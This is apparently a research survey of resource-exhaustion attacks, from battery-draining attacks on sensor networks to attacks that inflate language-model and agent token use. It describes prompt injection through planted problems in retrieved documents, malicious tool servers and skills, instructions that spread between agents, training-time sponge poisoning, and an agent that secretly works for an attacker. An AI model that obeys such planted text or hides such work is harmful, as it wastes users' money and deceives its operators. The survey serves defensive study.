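The standard deviations are large because the result depends on where the attacker is. For example, if the honest route is already long, a detour cannot multiply its length by much. Loops drain a few nodes heavily, while detours drain many more nodes but take less energy from each. In the worst case, a detour passes through every node, so the increase grows in proportion to the size of the network. The limit for loops is the maximum route length the protocol allows, which can exceed the number of nodes.

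These factors do not carry over to RPL. For most RPL traffic, each node chooses the next hop itself, and Vasserman and Hopper consider such protocols immune to both attacks. RPL does use source routes for downward packets in non-storing mode, but the root writes them. A malicious relay can still send a packet in the wrong direction. If the nodes formed a ring, the packet could then pass through nearly all of them, though Vasserman and Hopper think such a layout extremely unlikely in practice.

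### What counts as an attack if every message is amplified?

Vasserman and Hopper reject amplification as a test for attacks on networks whose nodes relay one another's messages. Amplification means that the attacker uses few resources and makes the victim use many, and security researchers often recognise denial-of-service attacks by it. In a relay network, this test would count almost all normal traffic as an attack. For example, when an honest node sends a packet to a gateway five hops away, it transmits once and four other nodes each transmit once to relay it, so the network uses several times as much energy as the sender.

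They compare a suspicious message with an honest one instead. A message is an attack if the network uses more energy on it than on an honest node's message of the same size to the same destination. The strength of the attack is the ratio between the two amounts. If the five-hop packet takes a 15-hop route, the ratio is about three, assuming that every hop takes the same energy. If the ratio is always one, the network is safe from such attacks. They leave out the energy the malicious node itself uses, since any node can run down its own battery.

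This baseline separates relaying from abuse, but it does not detect floods of ordinary packets. Each packet in Pu and Groves's attack takes the same path and uses the same energy as an honest packet between the same two nodes, so the ratio is one even though the flood drains the relays. The baseline would not detect Stajano and Anderson's thermometer attack for the same reason. Vasserman and Hopper hold the number of messages constant to isolate attacks that a limit on the sending rate would not stop. Covering floods as well would require comparing the attacker's total traffic over a period with that of an honest node, then deciding how much traffic an honest node may send.

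Studies in this field use several other baselines. Smith and colleagues compare an attacked network with the same network before the malicious node joined. For individual nodes, Ghaleb and colleagues compare a successful attack with one that their defence blocks. Dogan, Yilmaz and Sen (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Mobile Attackers on RPL-based Internet of Things*, compare moving attackers with stationary ones, so their results show only the added effect of movement.

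Dogan's group simulated ten networks of 50 nodes for an hour each, with one, three or five attackers moving at random at 5 km/h. They tested false version numbers, solicitation floods and the worst parent attack, in which a node sends its traffic through the least suitable parent. Depending on the objective function, movement raised the nodes' average power consumption by 0.40 to 0.69 milliwatts across the three attacks, because a moving attacker reaches more victims.

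The one exception was the worst parent attack in networks that choose routes according to the nodes' remaining energy, where movement did not increase power use when there were one or three attackers. When attackers sending false version numbers moved, the network sent fewer control messages, but its nodes used more power. Dogan and colleagues attribute the drop in messages to attackers moving out of range, so that their false DIOs reached no other nodes. This is another reason not to treat a count of control messages as a measure of energy use.

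### Retries in LoRaWAN

LoRaWAN devices do not relay messages, so an attacker has to make each device do more work itself. The most direct way is to block acknowledgements, which makes the device resend its message and listen for a reply each time.

Proto and colleagues' 2025 study of such attacks, which they call an emulation, is a calculation from the currents listed in manufacturers' datasheets. Transmitting draws an average of 61.7 mA, receiving 13.2 mA and processing 4 mA, so a LoRaWAN device uses nearly five times as much energy in a second of sending as in a second of listening. The Tmote Sky's radio, however, draws slightly more when it receives than when it transmits, so an attack on that node does about equal damage whether it makes the radio listen or send.

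In the calculation, a device transmits for one second and listens for two seconds every minute. Its average current is about 1.5 mA, so the 2,400 mAh battery from the earlier example would last about 68 days. Nearly all of that energy goes to sending the message and waiting for a reply, so resending each message once would cut the battery's lifetime to about 34 days. Sending every message eight times would cut it to about eight and a half days.

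Devices can make eight attempts even without an attacker. *LoRaIN* (2025) studied LoRaWAN under no attack and found that about 60% of packets needed up to eight transmissions, which used a lot of energy. A device that keeps resending may therefore just have a poor connection. Acknowledgements use little energy in a healthy network, and *Energy performance of LR-FHSS* found that turning them off saves only a little. The larger drain occurs when acknowledgements fail to arrive and the device resends its packets.

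*On the cybersecurity of LoRaWAN-based system* (2025) describes interference tests on real smart lighting equipment. Logs showed that the server received all the device's messages, but none of the server's replies reached the device before it ran out of retries. The device was therefore resending data that had already arrived. The tests did not measure energy, so the evidence for this attack combines an experiment that shows the retries with a calculation of their effect on a battery.

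### How much rests on simulation

The RPL energy figures here and Vasserman and Hopper's all come from simulations. Most of the RPL studies used Cooja, which runs the same compiled program as a physical node, so their results are good evidence for how the protocol responds to a false message. They are weaker evidence for energy use, because several of the studies used a simple radio model in which reception depends only on distance. Real links also fade and suffer interference, which adds retransmissions with or without an attacker.

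Many of the networks were also small. Dogan and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that a simulation needs at least 25 nodes to show how RPL behaves over several hops. Smith's and Ioulianou's groups each used seven for their main comparisons, and Mayzaud and Sehgal's group used 20. Ghaleb's results show that an attack can be harmless at two hops and serious at three, so a test on a small network can wrongly suggest that an attack doesn't drain batteries.

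Vasserman and Hopper's energy measurements also count only transmissions, not reception or processing. The runs lasted from ten minutes to five hours, but operators need batteries to last months or years. Applying a ratio measured over five hours to a battery's whole life assumes that the attack never stops, nobody removes the malicious node and the routes stay the same as batteries start to fail.

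Pu and Groves planned to repeat their experiment on physical nodes in an office, and Proto and colleagues call for tests in factories and on farms. Until such measurements replace the simulated ones, the causal chains deserve more confidence than the multipliers for energy use, which depend on how much the nodes slept, where the attacker was and which parts of the node the researchers counted. The causal chains follow from rules in the protocol, and different groups have reproduced several of them.

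## How can a single input make a model spend more than the task needs?

Ross Anderson, who described the thermometer attack with Stajano in 1999, also co-wrote one of the first papers on energy attacks against neural networks. In *Sponge Examples*, first posted in 2020, Ilia Shumailov, Anderson and four other researchers crafted inputs that make a network use as much time and energy as possible. Their central observation, quoted in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, is that inputs of the same size can make a network use very different amounts of time and energy.

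Some accelerators save energy by skipping the zeros among a network's internal values, and a typical input produces many zeros. An input that produces fewer forces the hardware to perform more operations, as the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that Shumailov's group increased both energy and latency roughly 30 times for language-processing models whose internals the attacker could read. In their test on a commercial translation service, a single input took several seconds instead of about a millisecond.

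This effect is more limited in today's large language models. In Ramani and Tantawi's formula, the time for each new token depends on how much text the model has already processed, whatever the words are. Attackers therefore try to increase the number of tokens, using methods that depend on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to an input will have the most effect. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, as is usual when attacking a commercial service.

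### When a response ends

A language model stops when it generates a special end marker or reaches an output limit. Suppose the model has the same probability *h* of generating the marker at every step, and the limit is *B* tokens. The average length of a response is then

(1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*B*</sup>) / *h*

In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) use this expression to derive a lower bound on the length of a response under attack. In a real model *h* varies from step to step, but treating it as constant shows how an attack and a limit interact. If *h* is 1 in 400, the average response is 400 tokens long. An attack that cuts *h* to 1 in 4,000 would raise the average to 4,000 tokens without a limit, but to only about 2,560 with a limit of 4,096. Even if the model never generated the marker, the response would stop at 4,096 tokens, about ten times the normal length.

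The largest possible multiple is therefore the output limit divided by the normal length. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks with a limit of 2,048 tokens on requests that normally averaged 325.5 output tokens. The most powerful attack multiplied the output by 6.29, which is 2,048 divided by 325.5. With a higher limit, the same attack might have multiplied the output by much more.

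That attack relied on a model that somebody had tampered with during training. Such attacks are a separate problem because the cause lies in the model and the input may be ordinary, so an operator cannot prevent them by screening what users send. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls a few of a model's training updates can make it use more computation on every later input. Wang and Zhang's group trained models to write the same text in more and shorter tokens. One model generated 2.56 times as many tokens as the original, although its visible answers were about 10% shorter.

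### Delaying the end and starting a loop

The most direct way to lengthen a response is to make the end marker less likely. In their survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues trace this idea to machine translation, where tiny changes to a sentence could push the output towards its maximum length. Later researchers applied it to large language models, with mixed results. The Engorgio attack made responses 1.2 to 3.6 times as long when Miao and colleagues tested it on three open reasoning models and three sets of maths problems, but about a fifth shorter in Wang and colleagues' test.

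*LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an input has less control over the end marker as the output grows. Its attack makes the model repeat itself, because once a model has repeated a passage, the probability that it will generate that passage again rises quickly. The paper reports that the attack reached over 90% of the maximum output length, against 20% for earlier methods. The tests covered 12 open models and two commercial ones. The attacker needs an open model to calculate the input, but can then try it on a service whose weights are secret. On DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, these transferred inputs worked around 40% better than those of earlier attacks, which does not mean that responses were 40% longer.

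The attack did less well in Wang's test, where responses averaged 45% of the limit and 2.84 times the normal length. A plain instruction to be verbose, without any optimisation, produced responses 2.73 times the normal length. When Miao's group asked a small reasoning model for an exhaustive answer to school maths problems, its output doubled, a larger increase than several published attacks produced on the same problems. Anyone allowed to use a model may ask it for a long answer, so honest users can also produce much of the effect these papers measure.

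Models also fall into loops without any attacker. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as training data improved, then returned with reasoning models, whose training texts contain a lot of backtracking and reflection. So if a response runs to its limit, an operator can't conclude from this alone that somebody attacked the service.

### Planting a second problem

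*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that makes a model generate more hidden reasoning tokens without changing its answer. Many applications fetch web pages or documents to help a model answer a question, and the attacker hides an unrelated problem in one of these sources. The model works through the problem before answering the user's question as usual, and whoever pays for the tokens gets a larger bill.

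The attacker never contacts the application. They need to be able to edit a source that it reads, and to test the planted text on the target model or a similar one. They do not need the model's weights. Kumar's group compared each model's reasoning on a question with the original source and with the altered one. These are the averages for OpenAI's o1:

| Task | Reasoning tokens, original source | Reasoning tokens, altered source | Tokens added | Multiple |
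| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a short passage | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46 |
| Factual questions with a web source | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 13 |
| Object placement puzzles | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10 |
| Team allocation puzzles | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6 |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 6 |

The multiples vary almost eightfold, but the number of added tokens hardly changes. The planted problem takes about the same amount of reasoning wherever it appears, and the 46-fold increase occurs where the original question needs very little. The number of added tokens is therefore more useful for estimating costs. GPT-5 used about 3,050 extra tokens on each factual question, or about three cents' worth at the $10 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues give.

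Across nine models, the increase on short passages ranged from 13 to 46 times. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at most doubled on the puzzles and mysteries. Accuracy usually changed by a few percentage points in either direction, though Claude 3.7's fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries. Models don't always reason longest about the problems people find hard. Kumar's group found that problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took fewer than half as many reasoning tokens as a simple logic puzzle.

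Miao's group tested four versions of OverThink on their own three models and found much weaker effects, ranging from about half to seven times the normal output. They used maths problems, which have no outside documents, so the planted text had no natural place in the input. When Kumar's group tested a rival attack, ReasoningBomb, on o1, it raised reasoning by only 12%. Researchers tend to test their own attacks, but not other people's, under the conditions the attacks were built for, so the original papers probably overstate an attack's effect and re-tests by rivals probably understate it.

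Newer models are not clearly safer. Kumar and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, generated 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. These figures don't account for how much each model normally generates, so a model that always reasons at greater length would also look more vulnerable. The comparison between OpenAI models is easier to interpret because o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens on factual questions. Under attack, o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610.

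A version of the attack that adds distracting details to images had smaller effects. In a test with only 15 altered images, it multiplied reasoning by 1.5 on Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2 on GPT-5 and 2.7 on Kimi K2.6. In coding agents, planted problems multiplied reasoning tokens by 1.1 to 12.7, depending on the agent and which file contained the problem.

### From open models to commercial services

*Chatter Attack* exploits a reasoning model's habit of checking its own work. The input leads the model to begin its reasoning with doubt, and the model then keeps reconsidering the problem instead of settling on an answer. Miao and colleagues tested a white-box version on small open models, transferred some of the resulting inputs to commercial services, and attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a separate black-box version. These are their results for one set of school maths problems:

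| Model | Attacker's access | Normal output (tokens) | Output under attack (tokens) | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | White-box | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | White-box | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 |
| QwQ-32B | White-box | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | Input transferred from gpt-oss-20b | 363 | 798 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Input transferred from the 7B model | 854 | 1,060 | 1.2 |
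| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Black-box | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 |

The paper's abstract gives only the highest of nine white-box results, 31.5. The nine results cover three models and three sets of problems, and the other eight range from 1.7 to 18. In the top result, responses averaged 81% of the 16,384-token limit, and the time per response rose from 4.7 to 105 seconds. Many responses reached the limit before the model gave an answer, and accuracy fell from 99% to 70%. On a harder set of maths problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 93% to 16%. Unlike OverThink, this attack often gives the user an obvious sign that something has gone wrong.

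The result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the most relevant to current services, because it is a recent model with 1.6 trillion parameters and the attack reached it through its public interface. On three more demanding benchmarks, including terminal tasks and expert-level academic questions, its output rose by 2.6 to 3.2 times, but the added amounts, roughly 3,800 to 9,300 tokens, were larger than on the school problems. In OverThink, by contrast, the number of added tokens hardly depended on the question. A plausible explanation is that problems requiring more reasoning give the model more steps to recheck.

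In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight models through a commercial interface in June and July 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and an OpenAI reasoning model. They searched automatically for short inputs that produce very long outputs, judging each input only by the length of the response. On four of the models, the search needed about 10,000 tokens to find an input that produced more than 4,000 tokens. On the others it needed up to 100,000, which cost 44 cents for the OpenAI model.

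ThinkTrap has no amplification factor comparable to those in the tables because its inputs are not modified versions of ordinary questions, so there is no normal answer to measure against. Li and Wang's group instead report output as a share of a 4,096-token limit. Their inputs also transferred poorly. Inputs found for one Llama-based model produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models, but often worked on models from different families fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek data. This suggests that the weakness comes from the later stages of training rather than a model's basic design. An earlier study of image and video inputs, *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (2024), also found that transferred attacks lengthened responses less than white-box ones.

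### Tokens and joules

Most of these studies count tokens and seconds, and few measure energy. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) reports energy use for InstructBLIP, a small open model that describes images. On 200 ordinary photographs, the model averaged 86 tokens, 4.9 seconds and 429 joules per image. Verbose images, an earlier white-box attack that makes subtle changes to a picture, raised these averages to 332 tokens, 17.8 seconds and 1,242 joules. Random changes to the pictures had almost no effect, so the increase depends on which changes the attack makes.

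Tokens rose by a factor of 3.9 and energy by a factor of 2.9. Energy rose less because part of it, such as the energy used to process the image, does not depend on the length of the answer. With a second set of pictures, the factors were 6.2 and 4.5. In both cases each additional token used about 3.3 joules, enough to run a Tmote Sky's radio for about 50 seconds. This energy per token applies to one model on one machine, and other hardware or larger batches would change it. Still, the close agreement between the two sets suggests that, on a given system, the number of added tokens predicts the added energy better than the factor by which tokens rose.

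### What a stream of long responses does to a server

An output limit caps the length of each response, but an attacker can send many requests. According to *ThinkTrap*'s abstract, the attack can reduce a service's throughput to 1% of its original level with fewer than ten requests per minute. Li, Wang and colleagues measured this on private servers and tested only response lengths on the commercial services, so the figure does not show that an attacker could do the same to a major provider.

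One test server had four older consumer graphics cards and ran an 8-billion-parameter model. Each malicious input kept it busy for around four minutes, and ten arrived every minute. The caches of unfinished responses filled the memory, and after the 80th input many requests failed. Limiting each response to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. The server's speed stayed stable only with a limit of 128 tokens, which is too short for most uses.

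Miao and colleagues ran a similar test on a data-centre accelerator with modern serving software. A request arrived every two to four seconds, and one in ten was malicious. The average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, the wait for the first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, and generation slowed from 79 to 60 tokens per second. Every user got slower responses, but the service kept running. The damage from a given number of extra tokens therefore depends heavily on the server's spare capacity. Neither test came near the scale of a large commercial service.

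### Overthinking and unbounded drift

Zhang and colleagues sort these attacks into two classes, overthinking and unbounded drift, based on how the model behaves and not on length alone. In overthinking, the model writes more than is useful, but the extra text is relevant to the task and the model stops normally. In unbounded drift, neither the task nor the model's usual stopping behaviour reliably controls the output, and the model may repeat itself or keep extending its text. If a response begins as overthinking and turns into a loop, they classify it by whichever process mainly prolongs it.

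*LoopLLM* clearly belongs under drift, and a needlessly detailed answer under overthinking. Other attacks are harder to place because the definitions depend both on whether the extra text serves the task and on whether the model can still stop. OverThink's planted problem has nothing to do with the user's question, yet the model solves it, stops and answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues class both OverThink and ThinkTrap as overthinking, although Li and Wang's group say ThinkTrap can cause generation that may never end. *Chatter Attack*, which appeared after the survey, starts with extra checking and often ends only at the output limit, so it has features of both classes.

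The RPL taxonomy of Mayzaud and colleagues instead classifies attacks by what they target and which node produces the load. An operator can use the survey's classes to decide what to look for in a response, such as repeated passages, but the classes do not identify where the harmful text came from. ThinkTrap's attacker sends the requests, while OverThink's attacker alters a document and an innocent user's request triggers the extra work. Both attacks count as overthinking, but blocking the account that sent the request would stop only ThinkTrap's attacker.

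Studies of both classes also use a model's normal behaviour as the baseline, and that behaviour may already be wasteful. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models produced long, repetitive reasoning for a sum as simple as 2 + 3. The reported multiples may therefore understate how far a model under attack exceeds what the task needs.

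## How do agents turn one request into many paid steps?

Even in ordinary work, an agent's total output for one request can exceed the model's output limit, because the limit applies separately to each call. If the limit is *M* tokens and the agent makes *n* calls, one request can produce up to *nM* tokens. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) limited each response to 16,384 tokens. Under their attack, agents generated an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per request, 3.5 to 5.5 times that limit.

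### How the reading adds up

Input grows too, because the agent sends the whole conversation again at every call. The formula from Zhang and Xia's group gives the total input over *N* calls, with a first prompt of *P* tokens and tool results of *T* tokens each:

*N* · *P* + (*N*(*N* − 1)/2) · *T*

In a harmless task such as finding a bug, an agent might make 20 calls to the model, with a first prompt of 2,000 tokens and tool results of 1,000 tokens each. The model reads the prompt 20 times, or 40,000 tokens. On each call, it also reads all the earlier tool results, which adds 190,000 tokens and brings the total to 230,000. The tools return only 19,000 tokens before the last call, so the model reads each of those tokens ten times on average, ranging from 19 times for the first result to once for the last.

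A long result therefore adds more tokens to the total the earlier it arrives. A file with 5,000 extra tokens adds 95,000 if the agent opens it at the first step, but only 5,000 if the agent opens it just before the last call.

Harmless tasks and attacks follow the same formula. An attacker who doubled the length of every tool result in this example would raise the total to 420,000 tokens. Doubling the number of calls instead would raise it to 860,000, and doubling both would raise it to 1.64 million, about seven times the original. Real totals also include the model's own messages, which the formula leaves out, but the total grows more slowly if the software shortens the history.

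Ordinary requests have also become longer. Zhang and Xia's group cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in which the average request grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025. A July 2026 revision of MCP made each request to a tool server independent of earlier ones, but this doesn't stop requests to models from growing, because the agent's own software still assembles the conversation.

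Zhang and Xia's group measured how much retained tool results add to cost by running the same 12 tasks with models from two providers, once with the full history and once with earlier tool results deleted. Keeping the history raised the average cost by 22% with one provider and 36% with the other. These increases are modest, probably because cached tokens are cheap and the provider charges for the prompt and output either way. In a version of the tasks where each step supplied a fact needed later, agents without the earlier results succeeded in only two of 12 attempts with each provider, while agents with the full history succeeded at least ten times.

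### Malicious tool servers in controlled tests

In several of these studies, the attacker controls a tool server that the agent already uses. Agents choose tools by reading their descriptions and treat the results as information about the task, so text from a server can influence what an agent does next. The attacker does not need to change the user's request, the model or the agent's software. The attacks make the agent produce a longer series of calls and, in some cases, longer messages in each call.

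Zhou and Zheng's group tested six models on two sets of tasks, with 464 requests in total. They compared the agent's output when it used an honest server with its output when it used a malicious one that offered the same functions. These are the averages for 203 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use:

| Model | Output tokens, honest server | Output tokens, malicious server | Multiple | Solved, honest server | Solved with long calls, malicious server |
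| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 | 100% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 | 98.5% | 82.7% |

Mistral Large has the highest multiple but generated the fewest tokens under attack. Its multiple is high because its normal output is short, as with OverThink. The number of added tokens differs between models by a factor of about 1.6, while the multiples differ by a factor of 7.5.

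Most agents still solved the task, so a user who looked only at the answer would often notice nothing. The last column counts only runs in which the agent both made the long calls and solved the task. It excludes any runs in which the agent solved the task without making the long calls, so accuracy may have fallen less than the table suggests.

Zhou and Zheng's group also tested OverThink on these tasks. They put the planted problem in the user's request because the tasks had no documents to hold it. The highest average output was about 13,000 tokens. Repeating the planted problem over six tool calls raised that to only about 15,400. Extra steps alone therefore don't explain the results in the table. The malicious server also made the agent write a lot at each step.

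The study did all of this in a simulator, with prepared tool results and one tool per task. Its main measure also leaves out input, which would probably be large, judging by the growth formula.

Zhang and Xia's group did measure input. They ran 243 sessions, including harmless ones for comparison, with six model families, among them GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. They divided each session's total input by the input of its first call, and the highest ratio was 14,293.

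That figure does not mean the attack made a task 14,293 times as expensive. The harmless bug search above would score 115 on the same measure, because it reads 230,000 tokens in total and its first call contains 2,000. With a first prompt of only 100 tokens, it would read fewer tokens in total, 192,000, but score 1,920. The attacked sessions began with requests of only two to ten tokens, although the first call also included whatever the software added. In a separate comparison covering all six model families, sessions under one form of the attack did score significantly higher than harmless ones.

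The maximum is also far from typical. In 11 runs of one attack on Llama-3.3-70B, the standard deviation of the score was about three times its average. The 243 sessions averaged only about six turns each. The average score tended to rise with the average number of turns, with a correlation of about 0.8. On Llama-3.3-70B, one form of the attack always ended within two turns and averaged a score of 22.6, while another averaged 385.7.

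When Zhang and Xia's group cut 44 recorded attacks short after two to four turns, the gap between the more and less affected model families shrank from about fourfold to 1.5-fold. Much of the apparent difference in vulnerability between models therefore comes from how long they continue.

### Attacks on complete agents

Simulators leave out much of what a working agent does, such as writing scripts or recovering from errors. Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tested an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, using commercial models. Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts, often from other people. The attacker in this study publishes a malicious skill. Dong and Lu tried three versions of the attack on each model and compared the input with that of a similar ordinary request:

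| Model | Input tokens, ordinary request | Input tokens under attack | Multiple | Output tokens under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 4.3 to 16.4 | 567 to 1,273 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 2,139 to 3,667 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 3.8 to 5.1 | 1,943 to 5,333 |

Output never exceeded 5,333 tokens, less than a tenth of the lowest average in Zhou and Zheng's simulator. One reason is that OpenClaw gives the model general tools, including a way to run programs, and some models used short scripts to produce the text the skill required instead of generating it token by token. DeepSeek did this early on, and its input hardly changed between the three versions of the attack.

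The extra tokens came mainly from rereading input. In Gemini's highest result, the attack added about 205,000 input tokens but only about 1,000 output tokens. In each model's strongest test, at least 90% of the input came from the provider's cache, which reduces the bill.

An agent can also use more resources and still fail. In the strongest test on Claude, the context window filled up, the software had to compress the history, and the agent never returned the expected result. The user would still have paid for about five times the usual input.

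Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, found much larger increases in another complete agent, the programming assistant Qwen-Code. They gave it 44 ordinary tools and 14 malicious ones, whose descriptions and results led the agent from one call to the next and eventually back to an earlier one. No single call looked unusual. They tested five models on seven programming problems and counted input and output tokens together.

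Increases in token use ranged from 5.5 times for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 142 times for MiniMax-M2, which went from about 46,000 tokens to 6.5 million. GLM-4.6 had a smaller increase, 101 times, but used 33.8 million tokens, five times as many as MiniMax-M2. Running time rose less than token use in four of the five models. This would make sense if much of the increase came from rereading, because models read text faster than they generate it.

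Lee and colleagues had to stop some runs that did not end on their own, so the multiple for those runs depends on when the researchers stopped them. GLM-4.6 used 971 times the normal number of tokens on one problem, so the average also depends heavily on which problems they chose. They selected seven that every model could solve without the extra tools, because models sometimes entered long loops on harder problems even with no attacker present.

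Lee's group also tested a simpler agent with 100 ordinary tools, and its token use rose by up to 14.6 times. On expert-level science questions, token use rose 2.5 to 10.8 times while accuracy hardly changed for most models. On a set of programming exercises, three models fell below 10% accuracy. *OTora*, a 2026 paper, calls attacks that increase reasoning or tool use but leave the answer correct "reasoning-level denial of service". The attack by Lee's group fits that description on some tasks but not on others. The attack in an earlier study, *Breaking Agents*, misled agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions and caused failure rates above 80% in several scenarios. Users would notice those failures more easily.

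The agent under attack had 14 more tools than the baseline agent, so part of the increase may come from the number of tools rather than from the attack itself. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes how reasonable tools can lead to longer series of actions and higher token costs when an agent has them all at once. Testing the baseline agent with 14 additional harmless tools would show how large this effect is. It is unlikely to account for a 142-fold increase, but it could explain part of the smaller ones.

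### Checking after the work is done

An agent has to decide for itself when a task is complete. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on this decision in business software sold by subscription. The attacker is a customer who sends the request and supplies a third-party tool. The agent completes the task, then keeps checking whether a background process has finished. New updates keep the process from finishing, and the tool reports this accurately.

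Yu and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one condition at a time. In one task, the agent made a median of 5 tool calls when the background process had already finished and 40 while updates continued. When the process stopped after ten updates, the agent made 37 calls and then ended normally. When the request did not mention the process, the agent never used the added tool. The agent therefore wasted calls only when the request mentioned the process, the tool was available and the updates continued.

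The study tested four models on selected tasks from several benchmarks. Across five sets of business tasks, the attacks multiplied the number of tool calls by a geometric mean of 10.3, ranging from 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 19.3 for Qwen3.8-27B. Sonnet 5 also had the largest single increase, on a benchmark of everyday applications, where its requests to other software rose from 29 to about 2,720, or 93.9 times. The agents passed the original task checks in all the attacked runs.

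Many runs ended only when the agent reached a limit. Qwen3.8-27B normally needed four or five calls to create a channel and post a message. Under attack, it used 40 calls (ten times the normal number) when the limit was 40 turns, and 200 calls (40 times) when the limit was 200. LoopTrap, a rival attack, also made it use ten times the normal number on this task under the 40-turn limit, but the tie shows only that both attacks used all the available turns.

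In one comparison, tool calls increased 7- to 10-fold and total tokens increased by a median of 8.7-fold. The growth formula predicts a much steeper rise in tokens when each result is long. The tool's status reports were probably short compared with the rest of the prompt, which would explain why tokens grew roughly in line with the number of calls.

### Other resources and other agents

An agent also uses memory and disk space on the computer that runs it. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues built AgentDoS, a program that searches for ways to exhaust these resources. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. By publication, 15 of the flaws had entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

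These flaws also involve data an agent stores for later. Luo and colleagues sorted about 2,000 places in the agents' code that store data by when the agent frees the space. Agents freed it after a single exchange in about 77% of cases, at the end of the session in 14% and never in 9%. One agent kept downloaded files after each session, so its disk could fill up over many sessions even though each session had its own limits. The request that uses up the last of the space can come from an innocent user.

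Luo and colleagues counted a flaw when the agent stopped responding, so their results don't include an amplification factor. They ran each agent with the minimum memory and disk space it required, or with 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if its developers hadn't specified a minimum. A larger machine would take longer to fill, but the agents would still lack limits.

In systems with several agents, one agent's output can become another's input. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) studied an instruction that keeps an agent repeating itself and spreads to every agent it communicates with. They tested it with four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in two open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. In groups of ten, between 30% and 92% of the agents got stuck, depending on the model and framework. A simpler attack with a one-off instruction left fewer agents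 stuck in six of the eight comparisons.

The share of agents that became stuck also depended on how they were connected. It was 92% to 98% when one central agent communicated with all the others, and 57% to 92% in a branching layout.

The evidence on speed is weaker. In the tests where all agents shared a conversation, the reported number of turns to reach the peak was identical for all four models and both frameworks, so it can't help us compare them. Zhou and Li's group measured how far the disruption spread but did not count tokens. Their results therefore don't show how much it would cost, since a stuck agent might use few or many tokens per turn.

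Agents can produce similar waste by accident. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) had access to email, a chat service and files. They fell into long conversational loops and responded to harmless requests by starting background processes that had no stopping condition. The paper cites earlier research that found circular exchanges in seven multi-agent frameworks.

In their survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues also cover LeechHijack, an attack in which an agent secretly does computing work for the attacker while appearing to work normally. They conclude that researchers have done little to analyse how the parts of an agent use resources, and that resource use in its memory systems remains largely unexplored.

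### Why the factors cannot be ranked

The highest published figures range from 16 to more than 14,000, but they answer different questions.

| Study | What it counts | What it compares that with | Highest factor | What that figure represents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | Input tokens | The first call of the same session | 14,293 | One session |
| Zhou, Zheng and colleagues | Output tokens | The same tasks with an honest server | 658 | Average for one model on one benchmark |
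| Lee and colleagues | Input and output tokens | The same problems without the malicious tools | 142 | Average for one model on seven problems |
| Yu and colleagues | Tool calls or requests to other software | The same task without the attack | 93.9 | One model on selected tasks |
| Dong and Lu | Input tokens | A similar ordinary request | 16.4 | Ratio of medians for one model |

The choice of measure alone can account for most of this range. Suppose an attack makes the agent in the bug search take 40 steps instead of 20, and the model writes 100 tokens at each step. Output tokens and model calls both double. Input rises from 230,000 to 860,000 tokens, or 3.7 times, and so does the total of input and output. Dividing the input of the 40-step run by the input of its first call would give a factor of 430 for the same attack.

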